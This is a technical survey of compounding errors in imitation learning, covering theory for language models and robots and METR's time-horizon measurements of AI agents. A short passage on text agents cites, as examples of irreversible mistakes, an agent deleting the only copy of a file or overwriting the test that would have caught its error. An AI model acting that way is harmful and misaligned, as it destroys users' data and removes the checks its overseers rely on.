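The guarantee depends on how often the task gives rewards, whether the model shares parameters across steps, and whether the demonstrator's policy is stochastic. In the table, L is log|Π|, and L₁ is the same quantity for the policies available at a single step. The entries omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Demonstrator | Parameters | One reward at the end (R = 1) | Reward at every step (R = T) |
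|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Shared | L/n | TL/n |
| Deterministic | Separate for each step | TL₁/n | T²L₁/n |
| Random | Shared | √(L/n) | T√(L/n) |
| Random, with recoverable mistakes | Shared | No separate result | √(TL/n) + TL/n |

A model with separate parameters for each step has to learn T different policies, so log|Π| grows with T. Rajaraman and colleagues proved their quadratic lower bound for policies of this kind, which is why the two results don't conflict. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, uses the same parameters at every step, so the rows for shared parameters apply to it.

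Demonstrators who choose actions at random need a different proof. Even a perfect copy of such a demonstrator will often choose a different action, so the chance of a disagreement no longer measures how well the copy has learned. The error now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. When every step gives a reward, the loss for a given n still grows in proportion to T, but keeping the total loss below a fixed number takes a number of demonstrations that grows with T². Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator. If no single action changes the expected reward by more than a fixed amount, the number of demonstrations need only grow in proportion to T.

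Language models used as teachers usually choose their words at random, so they count as random demonstrators. The slower rate may matter less for them, because its size depends on how much variance the teacher's random choices cause in the reward. A choice between two wordings that are equally likely to lead to a working fix adds no variance. For a pass-or-fail task, this variance is at most 1/4, however long the task is.

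The limits on interactive methods also hold for deterministic demonstrators. In one construction, nearly all runs start in an ordinary state, a few start in a rare one, and each run stays where it started. Two possible demonstrators differ only in the rare state. If its probability is well below 1/n, the learner will probably never see it in n attempts. If a later run starts there, a wrong guess loses a point at each of the T steps. DAgger can't help, because the learner can't query the demonstrator about a state it never reaches. Each mistake loses only one point, so the task is as recoverable as possible, but the average loss is still proportional to T/n, the same rate as for cloning.

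### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks whose length they could vary. In each one, a trained network acted as the demonstrator, and a new network with the same design learned from the demonstrator's recorded runs. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator earned at most 1 on average at every task length.

Walker2d rewards a simulated two-legged figure for walking, and BeamRider is an Atari game in which the player shoots at enemies. The runs ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and for these two tasks the demonstrators always took their most likely action. As length increased, the scaled loss hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples. The scaling divides out the growth in total reward, so the unscaled loss in Walker2d grew roughly in proportion to T. This is slightly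 surprising because Walker2d's actions are continuous, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that the log loss can fail with deterministic demonstrators in such tasks.

The third task was a driving game in which the agent can earn no more reward after a collision, much like the task where it cannot recover from a mistake. Loss rose only slightly in the driving game.

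The language task gave a less favorable result. A small transformer had to complete strings of three types of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. With the number of demonstrations held constant, the loss clearly increased as the required completions got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, because closing a longer string correctly takes a more complex policy, so log|Π| should grow. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the demonstrator's weights rose with length, and rose much less in the driving game. The explanation is plausible, but the measure is only a rough proxy for complexity. And if longer tasks generally require more complex policies, users will see performance fall with length whatever the cause.

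The experiments show that behavior cloning can handle tasks ten times as long without quadratic growth when the student can represent the demonstrator. They don't show that the log loss was responsible for the good results, because a squared-error loss did about as well in Walker2d and the driving game.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

Predicting the next token is behavior cloning with the log loss, so the theorems apply directly to language models. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the length of the answer affects the bound only through the distance between the model's and the demonstrator's trajectory distributions. Foster and colleagues therefore expect that compounding errors in language models come from poor data, unsuitable architectures, imperfect optimization or other obstacles to making that distance small, rather than from a fundamental flaw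 in next-token prediction. If they are right, an agent trained only by imitation could in principle match its demonstrator on very long tasks.

The theorems don't establish that present models come close, partly because log|Π| is so large. Counting every possible setting of a network with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, makes log|Π| about 78 billion. The bound would then require more than 600 billion demonstrations to guarantee anything, while Li and colleagues fine-tuned their agents on 684. This count greatly overstates what a pretrained model has to learn from demonstrations, since it can already program and needs only modest changes. Finer counts treat nearly identical policies as one, but they don't yield a useful number for a model of this size. The inequality between loss and Hellinger distance is more useful because it holds for any policy, however the developer trained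 it.

Longer tasks can also increase log|Π|, as they seem to have done in the bracket task. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a paper on agents that work through a computer's command line, counts two policies as the same if they act identically on every history within the training length. Increasing that length adds histories on which policies can differ, so the number of distinct policies can rise but not fall. When it rises, the learner needs more data to choose among them.

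In these results, n is the number of complete runs, so a 1,000-turn demonstration counts the same as a 50-turn one, although a human would need far longer to produce it. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead measures the demonstrator's work in labeled states. By that measure, a version of DAgger that asks about one state per round provably beats cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. The claim that querying the demonstrator has no general advantage therefore depends partly on measuring that work in complete runs.

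### When the model can't represent the demonstrator

Realizability is a demanding assumption for language models. A small student may be unable to reproduce a large teacher, and no model reproduces the whole distribution of text on the web. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens without it. They compared the trained policy with the best one available in Π, looking for a guarantee of the form

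$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star}\right)\;\lesssim\;A\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2\left(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star}\right)+(\text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows})$$

An amplification factor A close to 1 would mean that training finds nearly the best policy the model can represent. For the log loss, A can grow in proportion to T, however much data there is. If some policies assign zero probability to a demonstrated action, there may be no finite A.

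The cause is how the log loss weights rare failures. Suppose training can produce one of two imperfect models for a 1,000-step task with a deterministic demonstrator. Model 1 copies the demonstrator perfectly except in one run out of 10,000, which starts in a situation the model can't handle. In that run, it gives the demonstrated action a probability of only 0.1 at every step. Model 2 gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9998 at every step of every run.

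| | Average log loss per run | Share of runs with a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.23 | 0.01% |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 18% |

Model 2 has the lower log loss, even though it departs from the demonstrator about 1,800 times as often as model 1. Model 1's rare failure is so improbable under its own predictions that it dominates the model's average loss.

If each step gives a reward, this extra factor of T combines with R = T to bring back quadratic growth. Foster and colleagues had found a condition that prevents this for the log loss, but its measure of the model's shortfall heavily penalizes runs to which the model gives almost no probability, and Model 1 would fail it badly.

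Rohatgi and colleagues showed that the data contain enough information to do better. An existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, compares policies by the probabilities they give to whole runs and caps the influence of any one run. Its amplification factor stays constant as T grows, but it requires searching for the policy that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large networks. They also proved that any method that trains by adding up separate losses for each step has an amplification factor proportional to T in the worst case, even if it knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Their proof uses an example in which each step has its own parameters and the best policy's squared distance from the demonstrator is 2^(−T), so multiplying it by T makes no practical difference. The weakness of the ordinary log loss, by contrast, appears at distances large enough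 to matter.

The result also depends on the choice of distance. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) measures the gap between distributions over whole sequences by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected excess log loss, and obtains a constant approximation factor. Model 2 is better by this measure, but a user who needs every step to be right would still choose model 1.

### Noisy demonstrators and other theory from 2026

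Behavior cloning can look worse if the standard of success is higher than the demonstrator's own performance. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, considered a demonstrator that follows a good policy most of the time but takes an action from some other source with probability η at each step. The learner sees the noisy runs and has to match the clean policy. From recorded runs alone, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in the worst case by a factor of about

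$$(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$$

which is exponential in T. With η = 0.02, the factor is 2.9 for a 50-turn task and about 25,000 for a 500-turn task. If the learner can ask the noisy demonstrator about states it reaches itself, the number grows at most with the square of T.

These results are consistent with those of Foster and colleagues, who measured loss against the policy that produced the data, including its noise. A learner can easily match a noisy demonstrator, but the demonstrator itself may perform poorly. At η = 0.02, only 36% of the demonstrator's 50-turn runs and about one in 24,000 of its 500-turn runs would be free of noise. A developer who kept only clean runs would discard nearly all of the 500-turn runs.

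In an experiment on adding 31 numbers, Sriraman and colleagues first trained small transformers on a clean demonstrator's worked answers, and behavior cloning learned fastest. They then made each of the demonstrator's tokens random with probability 0.2, and every token after the first error random too. Cloning now learned nothing, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. Their own variant, in which the student always writes its most likely token, reached perfect accuracy. This strongly supports the mechanism, but the teacher was unusually bad. On grade-school math problems, on-policy methods beat cloning by a wide margin even with a clean teacher. That student had about a quarter as many parameters as the teacher, so part of the reason may be that it couldn't represent the teacher.

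Other work attributes the advantage of interaction to what a model must represent. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to imitate, but the second can correct any first action. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the first action, while DAgger only needs to learn the correction. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to longer tasks. If a demonstrator chooses between equally good actions by some complicated rule, a cloned policy has to learn the rule, but a learner that estimates the value of each action only has to learn that they are equally good. They proved that such a learner can match the demonstrator's reward if it can query the demonstrator, and that recorded runs alone are not enough in general. In simulated control tasks, their method outperformed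 both cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's.

Learning from the student's own outputs can also cause problems when those outputs are long. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that when a student learns from several teachers, the on-policy objective can favor a wrong opening over long outputs, even when it ranks the complete answers correctly.

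### What "horizon-independent" means

The term describes how many demonstrations a learner needs to match its demonstrator when total reward has a fixed range. A model with a given per-step error can still do worse on longer runs. If it gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.999 at each step, it follows the demonstrator through an entire 50-step run 95% of the time, but through a 1,000-step run only 37% of the time, and its success rate falls accordingly on a task where any departure means failure.

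The theorem is compatible with this because it allows per-step error to fall as tasks get longer. If mistakes are spread evenly, a model trained on n runs of 1,000 steps needs about a twentieth of the per-step error of one trained on n runs of 50 steps to reach the same overall success, but it also has 20 times as many examples to learn from. Whether error falls that much depends on how much the model learns from the later steps and on its capacity. Once a model reaches the limit of what it can represent, it stops improving, and its chance of departing from the demonstrator rises with task length.

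The demonstrations must also be as long as the task. If an agent trained on 50-turn runs is given a 1,000-turn task, most of its steps will have histories longer than any in its training data, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover those steps.

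## Why small errors grow faster in robot control

The bounds so far count the steps at which the copy picks a different action from the demonstrator's. A language model can match a demonstrated token exactly, but a robot that outputs a steering angle or a joint position almost never matches its demonstrator exactly. It therefore makes some error at every step, and the robot's response to the command can enlarge that error before the next step.

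### Actions that can't be copied exactly

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very easy learning task. The right action is a smooth function of a single number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees n exact examples. It can learn the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of producing exactly the right action at a new point is zero, however large n is. The per-step error ε is then 1, and Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound gives no useful limit. Foster and colleagues' bound fails as well, because two deterministic policies whose actions always differ slightly never produce the same run, so the Hellinger distance between them is at its maximum.

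For continuous actions it makes more sense to measure how large the error is. Whether a small error stays small depends on the machine. Engineers call a machine stable if disturbances fade. In the strong version that Simchowitz and colleagues use, two copies of the machine start in states x₁ and x′₁ and receive commands u and u′, and the distance between them satisfies

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\;\le\;C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

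with C at least 1 and ρ below 1. If C is 1 and ρ is 0.9, a nudge shrinks to 12% of its original size after 20 steps. A machine is open-loop stable if this holds when the commands are fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable if it holds while a policy is steering and reacting to what it sees.

One would expect cloning to be safe when the machine is open-loop stable, the demonstrator also keeps it stable, and both respond smoothly to small changes. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it isn't always. They constructed a family of such tasks in which a learner can reach a small action error δ, summed over a run on the demonstrator's own states, but in which every learner of a common type does much worse on at least one task when it acts alone:

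$$\text{extra cost}\;\ge\;c\cdot\min\{1.05^{T}\delta,\;\text{cap}\}$$

Here c doesn't depend on T, and the cap depends on how smooth the learned policy is. Ignoring both, an action error of 0.0001 becomes an extra cost of 0.013 over 100 steps and 1.7 over 200. A robot that takes 20 commands a second completes 200 steps in ten seconds. The classical bound multiplies the summed error by at most T, or 200 here, while 1.05²⁰⁰ is about 17,000.

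The result applies to policies that Simchowitz and colleagues call simple. A simple policy depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. An ordinary network trained to minimize squared error is simple in this sense. The bound holds for any training method, including offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded runs and their rewards. Knowing the reward therefore doesn't help a learner that can't practice on the robot.

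### Two machines with identical demonstrations

The proof uses two machines that the learner can't tell apart. Each has a position along a line and a sideways displacement from it. The demonstrators always stay on the line, where both machines behave identically and both demonstrators act identically. The demonstrators differ only in how they would correct a sideways displacement, which never occurs in the relevant demonstrations.

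Let a be the strength of the copy's sideways correction. For one choice of the construction's parameter, and a copy that matches the demonstrators on the line, the numbers are:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Each step multiplies a sideways error by | 1.5 + a | a − 0.875 |
| The demonstrator's value of a | −1.5 | 0.875 |
| Sideways errors shrink if a lies between | −2.5 and −0.5 | −0.125 and 1.875 |

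No value of a keeps the error from growing on both machines. The best compromise, about −0.31, multiplies the error by nearly 1.19 per step on either machine, so an error of 0.0001 exceeds 0.5 after 50 steps.

Without control, both machines would settle on their own. In machine A, the position along the line and the sideways displacement interact in a way that keeps both from growing. The demonstrator's actions on the line cancel part of that interaction, so a policy that copies them has to supply the missing correction. The initial sideways error comes from a separate region of the task, where the learner has to estimate a more complicated function and gets it slightly wrong.

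The learner could avoid this problem if it knew which machine it had, because it could then rule out every policy that makes that machine unstable. A policy with memory can also identify the machine by issuing a command and observing the response, then choose its correction accordingly. Policies that alternate between the two corrections, or pick one at random, can also avoid this particular problem.

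Simchowitz and colleagues tested the construction in an experiment. During a training run on 32-step tasks, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations kept falling while it performed worse when acting alone. This is a problem for developers, who usually use held-out error to decide when to stop training. Random commands produced less sideways displacement than any learned policy, because they don't react to errors and so can't amplify them.

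The guarantee is even worse if the machine itself is unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks where the demonstrator keeps an unstable machine under control, but the learner's extra cost grows like 2^T, up to a cap. This holds for every method that learns only from recorded runs, including methods whose policies use memory and arbitrary randomness. The number of state variables in these tasks has to increase with T, but only logarithmically.

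These are worst cases, and suitable data can rule them out. If the demonstrator's states are spread out enough around its usual path, and the demonstrator keeps the machine stable, the performance gap between a smooth policy trained by plain cloning and the demonstrator grows only in proportion to T for a given training error. Rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of tokens, as some robot models do, also partly avoids the worst cases. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that the rounding error grows only polynomially with T, but this also requires stable dynamics and a smoothness condition on the policy.

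### Predicting several actions at once

Many robot-learning systems use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before looking again. Control engineers are normally wary of this because the robot can't react to surprises in the middle of a chunk. But Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that not reacting within a chunk can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

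In the two-machine example, errors grow because the policy observes its own drift, applies the wrong correction, and then observes a larger drift. Within a chunk, this loop is broken because the policy doesn't react to new observations. If the machine is open-loop stable, the drift fades until the policy next observes the state, and with a long enough chunk it fades by more than the next reaction can add. The total error is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, where the constant doesn't depend on T. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the machine's stability and the policy's sensitivity.

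The theorem has two stability conditions. The real machine must be open-loop stable, and the chunk must be a plan that would be stable in some model of the machine, even if that model is wrong. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to output several actions without enforcing the second condition, and chunking still helped. On a version of the two-machine task, policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions all reached a training error of 10⁻⁶ or less. Errors still grew exponentially when the policy received a new observation at every step, but longer chunks largely prevented this.

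They also tested chunking on tool_hang, a difficult simulated robot-arm task, with 50 or 100 successful demonstrations from a trained policy. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, but very long ones lowered it again. With a chunk of 32 actions, the robot acted for about a second and a half without responding to new observations. Predicting long sequences but carrying out only the first action helped much less, so the benefit came mainly from not reacting at every step. The policy saw the full state and the demonstrator was deterministic, so the benefit could not have come from handling hidden information or demonstrators who switch between strategies, which are two popular explanations for why chunking helps.

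The arm in this task accepts target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves it to each target. This controller makes the system open-loop stable. Chunking seriously hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no such controller. Seo proved in *A Nonasymptotic Theory of Gain-Dependent Error Dynamics in Behavior Cloning* that the low-level controller's settings also change how strongly action errors turn into position errors, so two robots with the same training loss can fail at different rates.

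### Adding noise while collecting demonstrations

When the machine is unstable, a different policy design can't help in the worst case, and the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyzed a simple way to do this:

1. The demonstrator chooses an action.
2. The developer adds a small random disturbance before the machine carries it out.
3. The dataset records the action the demonstrator chose, without the disturbance.
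4. The demonstrator responds to wherever the machine ends up, and the process repeats.
5. The developer trains one policy on a mixture of these runs and ordinary ones.

Pomerleau rejected deliberate swerving partly because ALVINN would have learned to swerve. Step 3 avoids this problem because the disturbance pushes the vehicle off course but is never one of the actions to copy.

The machine can be open-loop unstable here, as long as the demonstrator keeps it stable. The machine, the demonstrator and the learned policy must also respond smoothly, and the noise can't be too large. Under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues bounded the squared difference between the copy's run and the demonstrator's, summed over the run, by a constant times

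$$\frac{T}{\sigma^{2}}\times(\text{squared error on the mixed demonstrations})$$

where σ is the size of the noise. Growth in proportion to T replaces exponential growth, with a single round of data collection and no queries about states the learner reached. This works because a copy's mistakes reach the machine through its commands, and so does the noise. The directions in which mistakes grow fastest are also the ones in which noise pushes the demonstrator furthest, so the data contain the most corrections where the copy will need them most.

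The ordinary runs, recorded without added noise, matter because the noisy runs rarely show what to do on the demonstrator's path itself. When there are many action variables, random noise nearly always pushes the machine about the same distance off that path. A policy can therefore fit every noisy run perfectly and still be wrong on the path.

In simulation, noise injection improved cloning on HalfCheetah about as much as DAgger did. On a humanoid it was more reliable than DAgger, which can collect poor data when the early policies perform badly. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance on HalfCheetah. Larger disturbances worked better, within limits, and the exact share of noisy runs hardly mattered as long as there were enough. All the demonstrators were trained policies in simulators, where a fall does no damage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that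 random disturbances may be undesirable for very dexterous robots. They would also be undesirable for a human driver in traffic.

A developer who knows how the robot moves can instead train for stability directly. In *Stable-BC*, Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) add a penalty to the cloning loss whenever small departures from the demonstrated states would grow under the learned policy. In their tests, this method outperformed existing ones in simulation and on a robot arm that learned a simplified game of air hockey from people. Its guarantees hold only near the demonstrated states. If the developer has no model of the surroundings, such as how a puck bounces, the surroundings must also stay close to those in the demonstrations.

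### Benchmarks that were too easy

Cloning often works well on simulated robots, even though errors can grow exponentially. In 2021, Spencer and colleagues offered an explanation using the three cases described earlier, which they call easy, Goldilocks and hard.

| Case | Can the model represent the demonstrator? | Do demonstrations cover the copy's states? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | More data and a flexible model |
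| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | Reweighting the demonstrations with a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Asking the demonstrator again |

In the Goldilocks case, their method runs the copy in a simulator and estimates how much more often it visits each state than the demonstrator did. If the copy visits a state five times as often, the demonstrated action there counts five times as much in the next round of training. With accurate estimates, the extra cost grows in proportion to T, and the demonstrator doesn't have to answer any more questions.

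Spencer and colleagues couldn't show this benefit on the standard benchmarks, which belong to the easy case. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 5,349 on the walking task Walker2d against the demonstrator's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah against 4,487. The gap was sizable only on Ant, a four-legged robot (3,353 against 4,186), where results varied widely between runs. They called for benchmarks in which the model can't fully represent the demonstrator but the demonstrations still cover enough states to make success possible.

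Errors can compound even in the easy case when actions are continuous, because finite data always leave some error. Zhang and colleagues found clear room for improvement over plain cloning on HalfCheetah, where Spencer and colleagues had found none. The two teams used different networks, training procedures and versions of the task, so whether compounding errors appear on a benchmark can depend on the setup. The exponential theorem proves that cloning fails on some well-behaved machines, but how many real robots resemble them is an empirical question.

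### What carries over to text agents

A language model's output is a choice among tokens. If it gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.9 and always writes its most likely token, it writes exactly what the demonstrator wrote. The computer then returns the same output, and the next step starts with no error to magnify. Further training might raise the probability to 0.95 without changing the command. The earlier bounds for discrete actions depend on the model being able to match the demonstrator exactly.

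Text agents also don't meet the definition of a simple policy, because they read the whole history of the task. An agent that doesn't know which of two systems it is working on can run a harmless command to find out, so the two-machine trap is a poor model of a coding agent. The trap becomes relevant again if a language model controls a robot by writing numbers as tokens.

Agents that edit files and run commands also lack the benefit of stability. In a stable machine, the effect of a disturbance fades, but a wrong edit to a file stays until someone reverses it. The guarantee for chunking depends on errors fading by themselves, so it doesn't apply to an agent that writes ten commands in advance and runs them without reading the output. Demonstrations that include a mistake and its repair are a closer counterpart to noise injection, but they only teach recovery from mistakes that the demonstrator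 can repair.

Some mistakes can't be repaired, even though every token is discrete. An agent can delete the only copy of a file, overwrite the test that would have caught its error, or submit an order on a web page. It then has no way back, as in the earlier task, and asking the demonstrator what to do next can't undo the damage.

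## How success falls with task length in language-model agents

A text agent can undo some of its mistakes but not others. If every mistake were permanent and the chance of making one were the same at every step, the chance of completing a task correctly would fall exponentially with the task's length. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning to argue against building AI on models that write one token at a time.

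### LeCun's argument

Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer out of the set of correct answers, and no later token can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If e is 0.01, the formula gives a 100-token answer a 37% chance of being correct and a 500-token answer a chance of less than 1%. Agents often write many thousands of tokens during a task, so the formula seems to imply that they can't do long tasks reliably.

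Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are equally likely at every position, independent of one another, and permanent.

Independence matters less than it seems to. Let $e_t$ be the chance that token t takes the answer out of the correct set, given that every earlier token kept it in. Then

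$$P(\text{correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

whether or not errors are independent. The curve is exponential only if $e_t$ stays the same throughout. If it fell with position, say as 0.1/t, an answer would be correct 47% of the time at 1,000 tokens and still 37% of the time at 10,000. A constant rate that gives 47% at 1,000 tokens gives 0.05% at 10,000. The rate could plausibly fall, because an agent often makes its riskiest choices early, when it decides what the bug is and how to fix it. It could also rise, since models tend to make more mistakes when their context contains earlier ones.

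Most critics attack the assumption that errors are permanent. A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong intermediate result, find that it fails a check, and replace it. A coding agent can read an error message and correct the line that caused it. In both cases the final answer is right even though some earlier tokens were wrong. Miranda's proposed test compares LeCun's curve with a mathematical model in which a run can recover after going wrong, so the chance of being on track can level off instead of falling to zero. Miranda expects the important difference to be between language models that work with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each attempt, and those that work without one.

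A defender of the formula could count only mistakes that can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and ignore ones like mistyping a variable name. The assumption that mistakes are permanent then holds by definition, but e becomes much smaller, and nobody can calculate it from a model's token error rate.

Another version of the argument concerns drift. If a model's predictions differ from the source of its training text by a fixed average amount per token, the chance that the source would produce the model's output falls exponentially with length. This is true, but it proves little about quality, because two competent programmers also differ in their habits, and one would be very unlikely to write the other's long program. Quality depends on whether the model still acts sensibly in situations that its training data rarely covered, which is the covariate shift problem again.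 That probably varies by subject, since forum threads and drafts contain many examples of people noticing and correcting mistakes, while published papers mostly leave them out.

### Flawless runs and expected cost

LeCun's formula gives the chance that a run contains no fatal mistake, while Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound gives an upper limit on the expected total cost of a run.

In the earlier task with no way back, with one slip per thousand steps, doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps raises the share of failed runs from 9.5% to 18% and the expected cost from 4.9 to 18.8. Failures only roughly double, while the quadratic cost nearly quadruples, because the exponential curve is close to a straight line as long as most runs still succeed.

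The formula also gives an exact success rate if its assumptions hold, while the bound covers only the worst case. Because e measures departures from correct answers, not from a demonstrator's actions, LeCun's argument applies to any model that writes token by token, whether its developer used imitation or reinforcement learning.

### What a small gain in step accuracy is worth

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, read the same equation the other way round. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the model's success rate falls to s at a length of

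$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The success rate falls to one half at a task length of ln 2/(−ln p) steps, which is 69 steps when the per-step success rate p is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. A gain of less than one percentage point in p therefore makes this length about ten times as long. Each doubling of the length requires cutting the per-step error rate by about half, so to go from 64 steps to 128, p must rise from 0.9892 to 0.9946. A developer who tested only single steps would see scores flatten near 100% and might conclude that progress had stopped.

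LeCun held e fixed and let n grow, while Sinha and colleagues examined what happens as e shrinks. Both analyses are consistent with the equation, and the practical question is how far developers can keep reducing e.

Under this formula, tasks must be much shorter to achieve a high success rate. A model with a step accuracy of 0.999 completes 693 steps half the time, but only 10 steps 99% of the time. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, but in their experiments step accuracy fell as the runs went on.

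### METR's time horizons

To test such curves on real agents, researchers need tasks of many lengths and a common unit of length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent's success rate is 50%.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, about four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's value. It then fits each agent's results with the curve

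$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also notes that a thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

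Horizons have grown quickly. In early 2025, the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. METR (2026), in a January note on the method's limitations, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes (95% confidence interval 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The intervals widened because these agents could already do most of the tasks, and few of the rest were hard enough to tell them apart. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

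On November 20, 2026, METR published a broader assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now completes tasks that take a person about one working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the original paper. Results were much weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

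The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

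### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute of human time. Success then halves with every additional stretch of length h:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

This is the same exponential decay that LeCun described, but with task length measured in the minutes a human would need instead of in tokens. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

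The model predicts that the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which matches the prediction within the margin of error. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's own curves, while using one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They completed about half the 1.5-hour tasks, which under the model implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their measured rate was above 20%.

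In a blog post in January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second number, the shape k:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

The hazard rate stays constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, with values of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. Newer models had lower hazard rates at every point in a task, but Ord noted that k, and therefore the pattern of decline, had changed little.

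The shape makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon:

| Shape k | Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, if the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 6% | 8.7 minutes |
| 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 31 seconds |
| 0.37 | 66% | 31% | 0.4 seconds |

A lower k makes an agent more likely to succeed on tasks longer than its horizon and less likely to succeed on shorter ones. On a task four times its horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds three times as often as LeCun's reasoning would predict.

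The human figure of 0.37 is somewhat doubtful. Ord pointed out in 2025 that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would make the group's hazard rate appear to fall even if each person's were constant. The METR note adds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

### High reliability is mostly guesswork

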